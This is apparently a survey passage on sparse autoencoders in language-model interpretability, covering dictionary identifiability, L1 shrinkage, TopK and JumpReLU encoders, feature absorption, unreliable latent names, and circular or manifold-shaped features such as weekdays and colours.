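Many dictionaries can reproduce the same hidden states. Suppose a model stores two features along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one is active at a time. If latents can have negative strengths, the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) reconstruct every hidden state just as accurately, but they need two active latents per token instead of one. Only sparsity distinguishes the two dictionaries. An autoencoder will therefore find the model's features only if the sparsest dictionary is the true one and the training loss leads to it.

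### When the sparsest dictionary is unique

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, studied data in which every vector is an exact weighted sum of at most $k$ out of $m$ directions. They assumed that different weighted sums of at most $k$ directions always produce different vectors, and that the data contain enough examples of every possible set of $k$ directions. Under these conditions, any dictionary of $m$ directions that rebuilds all the data exactly, using at most $k$ of them at a time, must be the true one, except that its directions may be ordered or scaled differently.

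When each hidden state contains $k = 2$ features, every state that contains features 1 and 2 lies in the plane through their directions, and every state that contains features 1 and 3 lies in another plane. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. If the feature strengths are drawn at random, three examples of each pair are enough to identify the planes. Ten features form 45 pairs, so 3 × 45 = 135 examples are enough.

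The general formula for the number of examples is $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$. For 16,384 features with 40 active at once, that is about $10^{122}$, while Bricken and colleagues trained on about 8 billion vectors. This number is sufficient but may not be necessary, and Hillar and Sommer point to experiments in which far fewer examples were enough. They also leave open whether training converges to the unique solution. For language, the bigger difficulty is that the formula requires examples of every combination of features. Some combinations never occur in text, such as a dog that is not an animal, so adding more text would not help.

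Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what a simplified sparse autoencoder recovers. It uses one matrix for both encoding and decoding, and has no bias terms or L1 penalty. They solved it for models whose overlapping feature directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. The best encoder measures each feature along that feature's own direction, so if the true strengths $x$ are stored along the columns of $W$, the encoder outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx)$.

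In one of their examples, feature 1 has a dimension to itself, and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along another. True strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 come out as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so feature 2, the strongest, looks weaker than feature 1, and feature 3 disappears. The reconstruction is still perfect, because both sets of strengths produce the same hidden state, (0.5, 0.2). The model lost the information when it stored the features, so no decoder could recover the true strengths from this hidden state alone. Opposite pairs also break Hillar and Sommer's condition that different combinations produce different vectors.

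Cui and colleagues prove that the true dictionary is optimal when features are extremely sparse and no two directions have a positive overlap. With features this sparse, an active feature is almost always the only one active, so negative overlaps cause no error. If there are also exactly as many latents as features, the true dictionary is the only optimum. But a space of $n$ dimensions has room for at most $2n$ directions without any positive overlap. For 4,096 dimensions that is 8,192 features, far fewer than the millions that advocates of superposition have in mind. Encoder constants can cancel small positive overlaps, as they do in the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues, but the theorem does not cover this case.

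### Shrinkage and the encoders that avoid it

Penalising the number of active latents would be the most direct way to encourage sparsity, but gradient descent cannot use this number because it changes only when a latent turns on or off, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that the L1 penalty is used instead because it has a useful gradient. However, the L1 penalty also increases with how strongly each latent activates, so it discourages strong activations as well as numerous ones.

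Take a single latent whose true strength is $a$, and let $z$ be the strength that the autoencoder reports. The loss is

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

Its derivative, $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, is zero at

$$z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$ and a true strength of $a = 1$, the loss is lowest at an activation of 0.8, where it is 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36, compared with 0.40 at an activation of 1. If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best activation is zero. If the penalty were instead $\lambda$ per active latent, the loss would be $\lambda$ at the true strength and $a^2$ at zero. The latent would therefore keep its full strength when $a$ is above $\sqrt{\lambda} \approx 0.63$ and turn off when $a$ is below it.

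| True strength | Best report with an L1 penalty | Best report with a penalty on the count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3 |

Shrinkage lowers the strength of every active latent by the same amount, so weak latents lose the largest share. Researchers can measure it in a trained autoencoder by holding the dictionary fixed and finding the strengths that minimise reconstruction error alone. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), this raised the strengths on average in autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty. It closed only part of their gap to a newer design called TopK, so shrinkage was not their only disadvantage. A similar test in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which also fixed the choice of active latents, raised L1 strengths by nearly a quarter on average and closed 91% of the reconstruction gap. The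 average strength for TopK did not change. Strengths from an autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty are therefore too low, which affects anyone who compares latents by strength or raises an alarm when one passes a threshold.

TopK replaces the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps the $k$ largest latent values for each token and sets the rest to zero. This avoids shrinking the remaining values and lets the researcher choose L0 directly. However, latents that never make the top $k$ get no training signal, so a common remedy is to add a small loss term that trains these dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every token, regardless of how much there is to describe.

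BatchTopK relaxes this restriction. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $n \times k$ largest values wherever they occur, so only the average number per token is fixed. After training, a single threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's latents don't depend on which other tokens are in the batch. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) found that the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. The marker at the start of a text, which carries little information, needed very few. BatchTopK reconstructed hidden states better than TopK in both language models tested.

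JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta$. Values below $\theta$ become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. If the encoder's value for a latent is 1 when its feature is present and 0.3 when there is only interference, an ordinary ReLU can remove the false reading by subtracting 0.3, but this lowers the true reading to 0.7. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 removes the false reading and leaves the true one at 1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the thresholds with a penalty on the number of active latents (L0). Raising a threshold slightly usually changes nothing for a single token, but across many tokens it turns the latent off for the few whose values were just above the threshold. The average L0 therefore has a slope, which can be estimated from tokens with values near the threshold and used for gradient descent. The researcher still has to find the penalty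 strength that gives the desired L0 by trial and error.

None of these designs comes with a theory of how many latents should be active. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the number from the hidden state. If the active directions are nearly perpendicular, the squared strengths should add up to roughly the squared length of the hidden state, so the paper's encoder adds latents until the two match. It reconstructs about as well as TopK and doesn't require choosing $k$. The paper's proof gives an upper limit on the strengths only if the overlap between every pair of directions is smaller than one divided by the number of other latents. No dictionary with more directions than dimensions can meet this condition, so the support for the method is experimental.

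### Why a latent for "animal" turns off on dogs

Sparsity itself causes a distortion that remains after shrinkage is removed. Suppose the model represents "animal" by a direction $p$ of length 1, and adds a perpendicular direction $c$ of length 1 when the animal is a dog. The hidden state is then $p$ for a cow and $p + c$ for a dog. A dictionary with the directions $p$ and $c$ reconstructs a dog with two latents at strength 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary with the directions $p$ and $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ needs only one latent, at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both dictionaries reconstruct dogs and cows perfectly, and both use one latent at strength 1 for a cow. The second has the lower L1 penalty and fewer active latents, so training favours a latent that seems to represent "animal" but is inactive on dogs.

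The encoder can implement this easily. With the weights $p - c$, the general latent gets a value of 1 for a cow and 1 − 1 = 0 for a dog. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect feature absorption and proved that training can reach it gradually. If the dog latent takes over a share $\delta$ of the "animal" direction, and all directions keep length 1, the cost of a dog is

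$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

This falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ through 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. Replacing the L1 penalty with TopK does not remove the incentive, because absorption means one fewer latent is needed to represent a dog, and TopK can use another latent in its place to represent something else.

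Absorption requires the specific feature to occur with the general one, but not necessarily every time. Chanin and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on four perpendicular features, and it recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present, while the other two features were unaffected. When 5% of the occurrences of feature 1 were without feature 0, the latent's activation still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever both features were present.

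Feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one, has the same cause. With enough latents, a dictionary can have separate directions for dogs, cats and cows, each containing a share of $p$, and no general latent. Independent features can also merge for a related reason. A latent for "red triangle" replaces two active latents with one, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

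### Measuring absorption with first letters

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real autoencoders using the first letter of a token, a general property with a known answer for every token. They prompted Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to name the first letter of words, and trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's hidden states. They then examined Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on the same model.

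One autoencoder had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", although a probe for the first letter classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. A different latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its direction overlapped with the probe's by only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's overlap. But its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

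Overlap with a probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information, so Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. For the word "short", zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they removed the probe's direction from that latent, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using first-letter information that the autoencoder had encoded in the "short" latent instead of a first-letter latent.

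They measured absorption on the tokens that the probe classifies correctly. The absorption rate is the share of these tokens on which every first-letter latent is inactive and one other latent, aligned with the probe, clearly has the largest effect. This rate leaves out cases in which the main latent is only weakened or several latents absorb the feature together, so it probably underestimates the problem. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including L1 and TopK autoencoders on other models. The rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity. Less sparse autoencoders missed fewer words but produced more false positives, and none performed as well as the probe.

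First letters are an unusually severe test. The word "short" always starts with S, so the dependence is perfect, and the specific latents are easy to learn because each responds to a single token. A topic such as tennis has no such fixed list of words. But "is a dog" and "is an animal" have the same logical relation, and anyone using a latent for deception as a safety monitor would need to know which kinds of deception activate a narrower latent instead.

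Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training loss to counter this. They arrange the latents in nested groups, like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the hidden state on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors of all the groups:

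$$L = \sum_{j} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{j} \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from group $j$ alone. Suppose the smallest group contains the "animal" latent and no latent for dogs. If "animal" is active on a dog, this group's error is the missing $c$, with a squared length of 1. If it is inactive, the error is the whole of $p + c$, with a squared length of 2. Turning the general latent off now has a cost that the dog latent cannot make up, because it belongs to a later group.

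On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 latents active on average, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested design and 0.49 for ordinary BatchTopK. The nested design used one latent for each first letter, while BatchTopK used about three. The nested design explained slightly less variance (70% versus 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption is a product of the training loss and not a fundamental limit of sparse autoencoders, and their results for first letters support this. However, the design rewards early latents for explaining a lot of variance, so it gives less protection to a general concept that contributes little to the hidden state.

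Some absorption also remains. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with an ellipsis to break up common token combinations. On Gemma-2-2B with 20 active latents, this improved the nested design's absorption score from 90.8 to 94.6, where higher is better. With 80 active latents, the score fell from 99.0 to 97.3. On Pythia-160M, masking improved the score at all four sparsity levels tested, from 20 to 160 active latents. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder instead, using matching pursuit, a classical algorithm that picks one direction at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next.

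### What an optimal dictionary cannot contain

Chanin and colleagues compared particular dictionaries and showed that the absorbing one has a lower loss. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) assumed an L1 loss and an ideal encoder that always finds the best latent strengths, and derived conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet, whatever the data. An optimal dictionary therefore has no latent that turns on only while some other latent is active.

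For two latents, "dog" and "labrador", the condition limits the overlap $\rho$ between their directions. It uses the strength of "labrador" on each token where "dog" is inactive, minus the overall average strength of "labrador" and divided by that average. Dorrell proves that $-\rho$ must lie between the smallest and largest of the resulting values. If "labrador" is active only on dogs, its strength on all these tokens is zero, so every value is −1. Then $\rho$ must be 1, so the two latents have the same direction. If the second latent instead has an average strength of 0.05, and its strength on tokens without "dog" ranges from 0 to 1, the values run from −1 to 19 and any overlap is allowed.

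A general latent therefore cannot coexist at an optimum with a specific latent that is always active alongside it, however far apart their directions are. Splitting and absorption both avoid this by making the latents mutually exclusive. After absorption, for example, a general "animal" latent is active only for animals that don't have their own latent. The lack of a concept hierarchy in an autoencoder is therefore not evidence that the language model lacks one.

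The same theory explains why some latents come in pairs with opposite directions. For a quantity that varies along one dimension, the total strength is lowest when the autoencoder's offset is at the median value. If the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of the tokens, the median equals that minimum, and one latent can represent all higher values. Otherwise there are values on both sides of the median, and because strengths cannot be negative, the autoencoder needs one latent for each side. An always-active feature such as a city's longitude would appear as two latents, roughly "east" and "west", although the model stores a single number.

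Dictionary size also has no natural limit. Whenever two latents with different directions are active together, a single latent pointing along their sum incurs a smaller penalty. For two perpendicular latents, each with an activation of 1, the total activation falls from 2 to about 1.41. If there are enough latents, the dictionary with the lowest loss has one for every distinct direction from the offset to a hidden state. In the limit, that can mean one latent per hidden state. Splitting ends only when every reconstruction error is shorter than $\lambda/2$, because below that length a new latent adds more to the penalty than it removes from the squared error. The number of latents in a dictionary is therefore not a count of the model's features, which matters for studies of increasingly large dictionaries.

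Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an ordinary autoencoder trained on OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. Violations appeared when the text was French, German or computer code, which differ from the autoencoder's training data. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. These results suggest that the theory describes real autoencoders on familiar text, but the test is easy to pass. A pair can satisfy the condition even if the more specific latent is active without the other on only a few tokens, and a dictionary that satisfies it is not necessarily optimal.

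### The geometry each encoder assumes

Unlike Dorrell's ideal encoder, real encoders cannot find every set of strengths, and *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that their limits also affect which concepts an autoencoder finds. With ReLU and JumpReLU, a latent is active for all hidden states on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. With TopK, a latent also has to outrank the others, which makes the region where it is active more flexible and mainly dependent on direction. But because TopK activates the same number of latents for every hidden state, it suits concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions.

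They also built an encoder called SpaDE, which compares the hidden state with a set of learned points and activates the nearest ones. The number of active latents can vary, and the region where a latent is active can be a small patch surrounded by other concepts.

| Encoder | Where a latent is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
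| TopK | Wherever it ranks among the top $k$ | Those that differ in direction and have equal numbers of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Those that lie at a distance from one another |

Hindupur and colleagues tested the role of flat boundaries using clusters of points in two dimensions, some close to the centre and others further out. ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified an outer cluster perfectly, but their F1 scores for an inner one never exceeded 0.5, because any flat boundary that included it also included parts of other clusters. SpaDE scored 1 on both. In another test, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other encoders used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

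It is unclear whether concepts in language models look like these clusters. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) draws the same contrast between treating concepts as directions, as standard autoencoders do, and treating them as points. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, a concept such as "is about tennis" adds a direction to whatever else the hidden state contains, and a method based on nearby points has no obvious advantage. Hindupur and colleagues report higher F1 scores for SpaDE on parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and on ten classes of photographs in a vision model, but each example in these tests belongs to exactly one concept. A passage of ordinary text can be about tennis, written in French and sarcastic at once, and they did not test that case.

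## Observation: what latents in trained language models respond to

In 2023, two groups trained sparse autoencoders on language models and found many latents that respond to a recognisable concept. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and Bricken and colleagues on the 512 MLP neurons of their one-layer model. Later studies found problems that the two groups' tests had mostly missed. Some concern only the names people give to latents, while others concern the assumption that a model stores concepts sparsely, or as single directions.

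### Latents compared with neurons and other directions

Cunningham and colleagues compared the automated interpretability scores of 150 latents with those of 150 directions from each of several other methods. The other methods were single coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, PCA, and independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for directions along which the data are least like a bell curve. The latents scored far higher in the early layers. By layer 4, ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the latents had almost no advantage.

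Independent component analysis (ICA) did best among the alternatives to sparse autoencoders, probably because it also favours sparse features. A feature that is usually absent but occasionally strong has a long-tailed distribution, while interference from many other features adds up to roughly a bell curve. In the residual stream, single coordinates did no better than random directions, so outperforming them there means little.

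The decline in later layers may be partly due to the scoring procedure, which used only the text that activates each feature. Features near the output may be easier to describe by the tokens they make more likely than by that text. Cunningham and colleagues still found clear latents in the final layer of Pythia-70M, including one that predicts closing brackets.

Scores were about as high for dictionaries with fewer latents than the hidden state has dimensions. A larger dictionary explains more of the hidden state, but interpretable latents alone are no evidence that a model stores more features than it has dimensions.

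Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect the model's output. They used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran the model on a second version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", then copied the strengths of selected latents from that run into a run on the first version. They needed to copy fewer latents than principal components to match the model's output on the second version to a given accuracy. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. But autoencoders trained with a stronger penalty could not match the output as closely, because their reconstructions were less accurate.

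The method worked less well on MLP layers, where many latents died during training. Bricken and colleagues reduced this problem by regularly resetting dead latents to match inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and studied one with 4,096 in detail. In that dictionary, 168 latents were never active on 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million.

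In a blind test, Jermyn rated 412 ranges of activation strength from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In a separate test, Claude was given the name of a latent or neuron and guessed whether that latent or neuron makes a given token more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing. The second test is harder to pass by accident, since the autoencoder is not trained on the model's output.

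### Following the Arabic-script latent

Autoencoders for random models can score nearly as well on interpretability as those for trained models, so the more convincing evidence in Bricken and colleagues' study comes from testing single latents in several ways. One latent seemed to respond to Arabic script, which is also used for Farsi and Urdu. The script's character codes fall in known ranges, so the team could automatically estimate whether each token belonged to text in that script.

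Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. The share was 98% when the latent's activation was above 5 and 25% when it was barely active. Even among the weak activations, Arabic script was therefore about 190 times as common as in the training data, although three quarters of those activations were on other text.

The latent also missed some Arabic text. In a random sample, it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and a different Arabic latent was active on exactly those five. The tokeniser often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and the main latent usually responded only to the second while another latent responded to the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's strength and the automatic test for Arabic script was 0.74. A better name for the latent would be "most Arabic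 script, except where a more specific latent is active", which is the same pattern as absorption.

The team checked the latent's effect on the output by calculating which next tokens its direction makes more likely. Tokens used in Arabic script formed a separate group with the largest increases. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text and better at predicting a full stop that other scripts also use. When the team gave the model the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10" and fixed the latent at its highest observed strength, the model generated text that matched the latent's name. These effects are easier to establish in a one-layer model, where a latent acts on the output almost linearly, than in a model with many layers.

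No single neuron responded to Arabic script the way the latent did. Only one neuron had any Arabic script among its 20 strongest examples, and only in one of them. The latent's direction had substantial weights on at least 27 neurons. The neuron that best matched the latent's activity responded to a mixture of languages other than English. When the team trained a second language model from a different random start, its autoencoder had a latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the first latent's, so the direction reflects something that training on this text reliably produces.

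Bricken and colleagues say they chose the latent because its concept is easy to test. Three other latents, for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing computer data as text), had correlations of 0.80, 0.55 and 0.38 with their automatic tests. The tests caused some of the disagreement. For example, the base64 test also accepted hexadecimal strings, which had their own latent. The evidence for most latents is weaker, because nobody can write a simple test for a concept such as "is about fantasy games".

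### How much performance the reconstruction keeps

A dictionary could contain many good latents and still leave out most of what the model uses. Bricken and colleagues measured this by comparing the cost of using the reconstruction with the cost of removing the layer:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{reconstruction}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction loss and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when all the layer's activations are set to zero. The dictionary with 4,096 latents recovered 79%, and the one with 131,072 recovered 94.5%.

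These percentages depend heavily on how much zeroing the hidden states raises the loss. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rise in perplexity from 25 to 40 on Pythia-70M, which is an increase in loss of $\ln(40/25) \approx 0.47$ per token. If zeroing the same hidden states left the model guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens, the reconstruction would have recovered 94% of the loss, even though the model had become much worse. Bricken and colleagues note that the remaining few percent may involve a very large number of rare features, and that a recovered percentage includes the contributions of latents nobody has interpreted.

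### Names that fit only the strongest activations

In Jermyn's ratings, as in the Arabic example, strong activations fit a latent's name better than weak ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* suggests this may be because the latent's direction differs slightly from the feature's, so other features activate it weakly.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, argues that this matters more than researchers admit. It discusses the famous "Golden Gate Bridge" latent from Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger Anthropic model. The post estimates by eye from Anthropic's graph that less than 10% of the latent's activations are strong enough for the name to fit. Anthropic's own automated method rated the median text that activates the latent as irrelevant to the bridge. The name is good enough for steering, where researchers set the latent to an extreme value. It could be useless for a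 monitor that shuts a model down whenever a "code error" latent is active, because most alarms would be false. Raising the threshold would remove false alarms but would also miss real errors.

One commenter objects that activations should count in proportion to their strength, because removing weak ones harms the model's predictions less. For example, if a latent is active on ten tokens, once at strength 10 on its named concept and nine times at strength 1 on other things, its name fits 10% of its activations but 53% of its total activation strength. The commenter concedes that weak activations still matter, since the model may use them in other computations, and a combination of weakly active latents could in principle represent deception.

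Weak activations that don't fit a latent's apparent concept make the latent harder to name. They can occur even if features are sparse and linear, because a slightly misaligned direction would produce them. But they make L0 a poor count of the concepts present in a token, because L0 counts a weak, irrelevant activation the same as a strong one.

Names can also be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) checked names by generating texts to fit them and measuring whether the latent activated. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, described one as responding to web development instructions, but texts written to fit this description did not activate it. It responded to code in the programming language Dart. Neuronpedia described another as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both latents were more specific than their names, so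 the error came from the naming procedure. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested five latents with names related to coffee on terms chosen to match each name. The one named "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" hardly responded to any of the terms.

A latent's name may correctly describe the text that activates it and still be a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied latents that are active when a chatbot disclaims having feelings or opinions because it is an AI. In Gemma-2-2B, subtracting the latent's direction, scaled to about a quarter of the typical length of a hidden state, removed the disclaimers, as expected, but also made the model speak as a collective "we". In Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, adding the direction of a similar latent replaced the disclaimer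 with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those outputs were fully coherent. A search through the 50 Qwen latents most associated with this style of answer found no other that switched the voice coherently. Because these changes to the hidden state are large, the results may partly reflect how a model behaves in unfamiliar states. They are a reason to name a latent's effect separately from its trigger, but not a reason to doubt that the model stores features sparsely.

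### Latents that track a function

The latent names so far all describe a topic or a piece of text. Some latents seem instead to follow an operation that the model performs on whatever the text contains. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind value-like and the second pointer-like. A latent for the city of Paris would be value-like. A latent that helps the model copy the word that followed an earlier phrase would be pointer-like, since the word can be anything.

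They searched for pointer-like latents in three autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents. The model's tasks included continuing a repeated sequence of random words and learning from examples in the prompt that "produce" and "smell" together stand for "find". A latent qualified if it was active on at least 90% of a task's examples, across many different sets of words. Between 4 and 78 latents qualified for each task and autoencoder. Several recurred across tasks, and none was among the latents that Hoang and colleagues had selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in.

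Latents that are active this often might have nothing to do with the task, so Hoang and colleagues tested this by switching them off. In the word-association task, removing nine latents from a TopK autoencoder cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected latents reduced accuracy more than removing such controls in all twelve combinations of task and autoencoder, although in one of them accuracy fell by only 4.3 percentage points.

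Hoang and colleagues then removed one latent at a time in up to 64 contexts and compared the changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. Of the 239 latents selected for the prompt-based tasks, 80 had effects that the method could classify. Of those, 74 had diffuse effects, and only three pushed the output in a consistent direction, as a simple control for the output always would. Varying directions make sense for copying, which has to favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

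Latents for factual knowledge were more orderly but still rarely simple. Of the 10,632 with enough data, only 25 had one consistent direction of effect. Depending on the autoencoder, 14% to 36% had effects with some low-dimensional structure, usually involving several directions.

A topic is therefore the wrong kind of name for some latents, and a latent's name is a poor predictor of its effect on the output. The results are still consistent with linearity in the hidden state, because removing a latent always shifts the hidden state along the same direction, and later layers turn that shift into different outputs in different contexts. They are also consistent with sparsity, because a latent that is active throughout a copying task may rarely be active in ordinary text. All the experiments used one layer of one model.

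### Days of the week and other circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) accepted that a hidden state is a sum of a few features, but challenged the idea that each feature has a single direction. They looked for features that need two or more dimensions and do not separate into simpler ones. Latitude and longitude are two separate features if they vary independently, so they do not qualify. A set of dog breeds also does not qualify if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

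To find candidates, they grouped latents with similar directions, reconstructed the hidden states from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the plots for three groups showed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, all in order. In Mistral 7B, they found circles of days and months.

A sparsity penalty tends to divide such a circle among many latents. Put day $k$ at the point

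$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Four latents pointing right, left, up and down could reconstruct all seven days. Day 1 would need two of them, with strengths of 0.62 and 0.78, which total about 1.41. A latent pointing straight at day 1 would need a strength of only 1, so the penalty favours a separate latent for each day. Each can have an accurate name, such as "Monday", but the names do not show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

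Mistral 7B uses this order. It correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as which day is two days from Monday, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Engels and colleagues replaced the hidden state's position on the weekday circle with that of another day and set the rest of the hidden state to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the other day nearly as much as replacing the whole hidden state did. When they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

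This is evidence against the idea that every feature is a single direction. The circle still lies in a flat plane, so two directions are enough to describe it, but neither direction is a feature in its own right. Engels and colleagues therefore proposed that a hidden state is

$$h = \sum_i V_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ is a short list of numbers, such as the two coordinates of a weekday, and the columns of $V_i$ are the directions that go with them. Most of the $f_i$ are zero on any given token, so sparsity survives. It is unclear how much of a model works this way. They examined 1,000 groups of latents in GPT-2 and said that they did not know why they had not found more features of this kind that they could interpret.

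A model may represent the days of the week as points on a circle without using the space between them. In *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim moved hidden states around the weekday circle at an early layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for concepts that might occupy the gaps between days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the hidden state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train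 time by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it the same distance along a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the hidden state moved closer to the centre but stayed lined up with one of the days, so uncertainty didn't fill the gaps either.

If this is right, standard latents suit weekdays better than the circular arrangement implied, because each day has its own direction and the strength along it reflects how clearly the text indicates that day. The evidence that the model uses the circle for arithmetic still stands. Gupta and colleagues also warn that weekdays have only seven separate values, so a continuous concept such as colour may behave differently.

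### Surfaces divided among many latents

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* covers several continuous concepts, including temperature, colour and age, in Llama-3.1-8B. A manifold here is a curve or surface along which the hidden state moves as the concept changes. Colours, for example, lie on a bowl-shaped surface, where hue varies around the bowl and lightness varies along another dimension. Moving the hidden state between points on these manifolds changed the model's answers smoothly. Gupta and colleagues found that smooth changes at a late layer can hide abrupt steps at an earlier one, so this test alone does not show that the concept is continuous throughout the model.

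An autoencoder could represent a manifold with a small, fixed group of latents whose strengths vary along it, or it could give each latent its own small region. The study trained five types of autoencoder, including TopK, JumpReLU and the nested Matryoshka design, and found an inefficient mixture of the two, which it calls dilution. Many latents covered overlapping regions, and reconstructing a manifold took far more latents than the manifold has dimensions. On the manifold of years, most of the autoencoders had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

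A person who looks at one such latent sees years ending in 7 and may never notice that the model represents a timeline. The study therefore recommends interpreting groups of latents. Grouping them by similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did, worked poorly in its tests, since latents for distant parts of a surface can point in very different directions. Grouping them by how the activity of one latent depends on that of another worked better, and this included pairs that tend not to be active together. This method recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The study calls such grouping a workaround because latents that respond to several things obscure the pattern.

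If manifolds like these are common, the single-direction version of linearity is wrong for many concepts, and names for single latents will be misleading. The study still models a hidden state as a sum of a few manifolds out of many, so it assumes sparsity at the level of whole concepts without testing it. But L0 becomes harder to interpret because a single colour or year may activate several latents.

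### Structure in what the autoencoder misses

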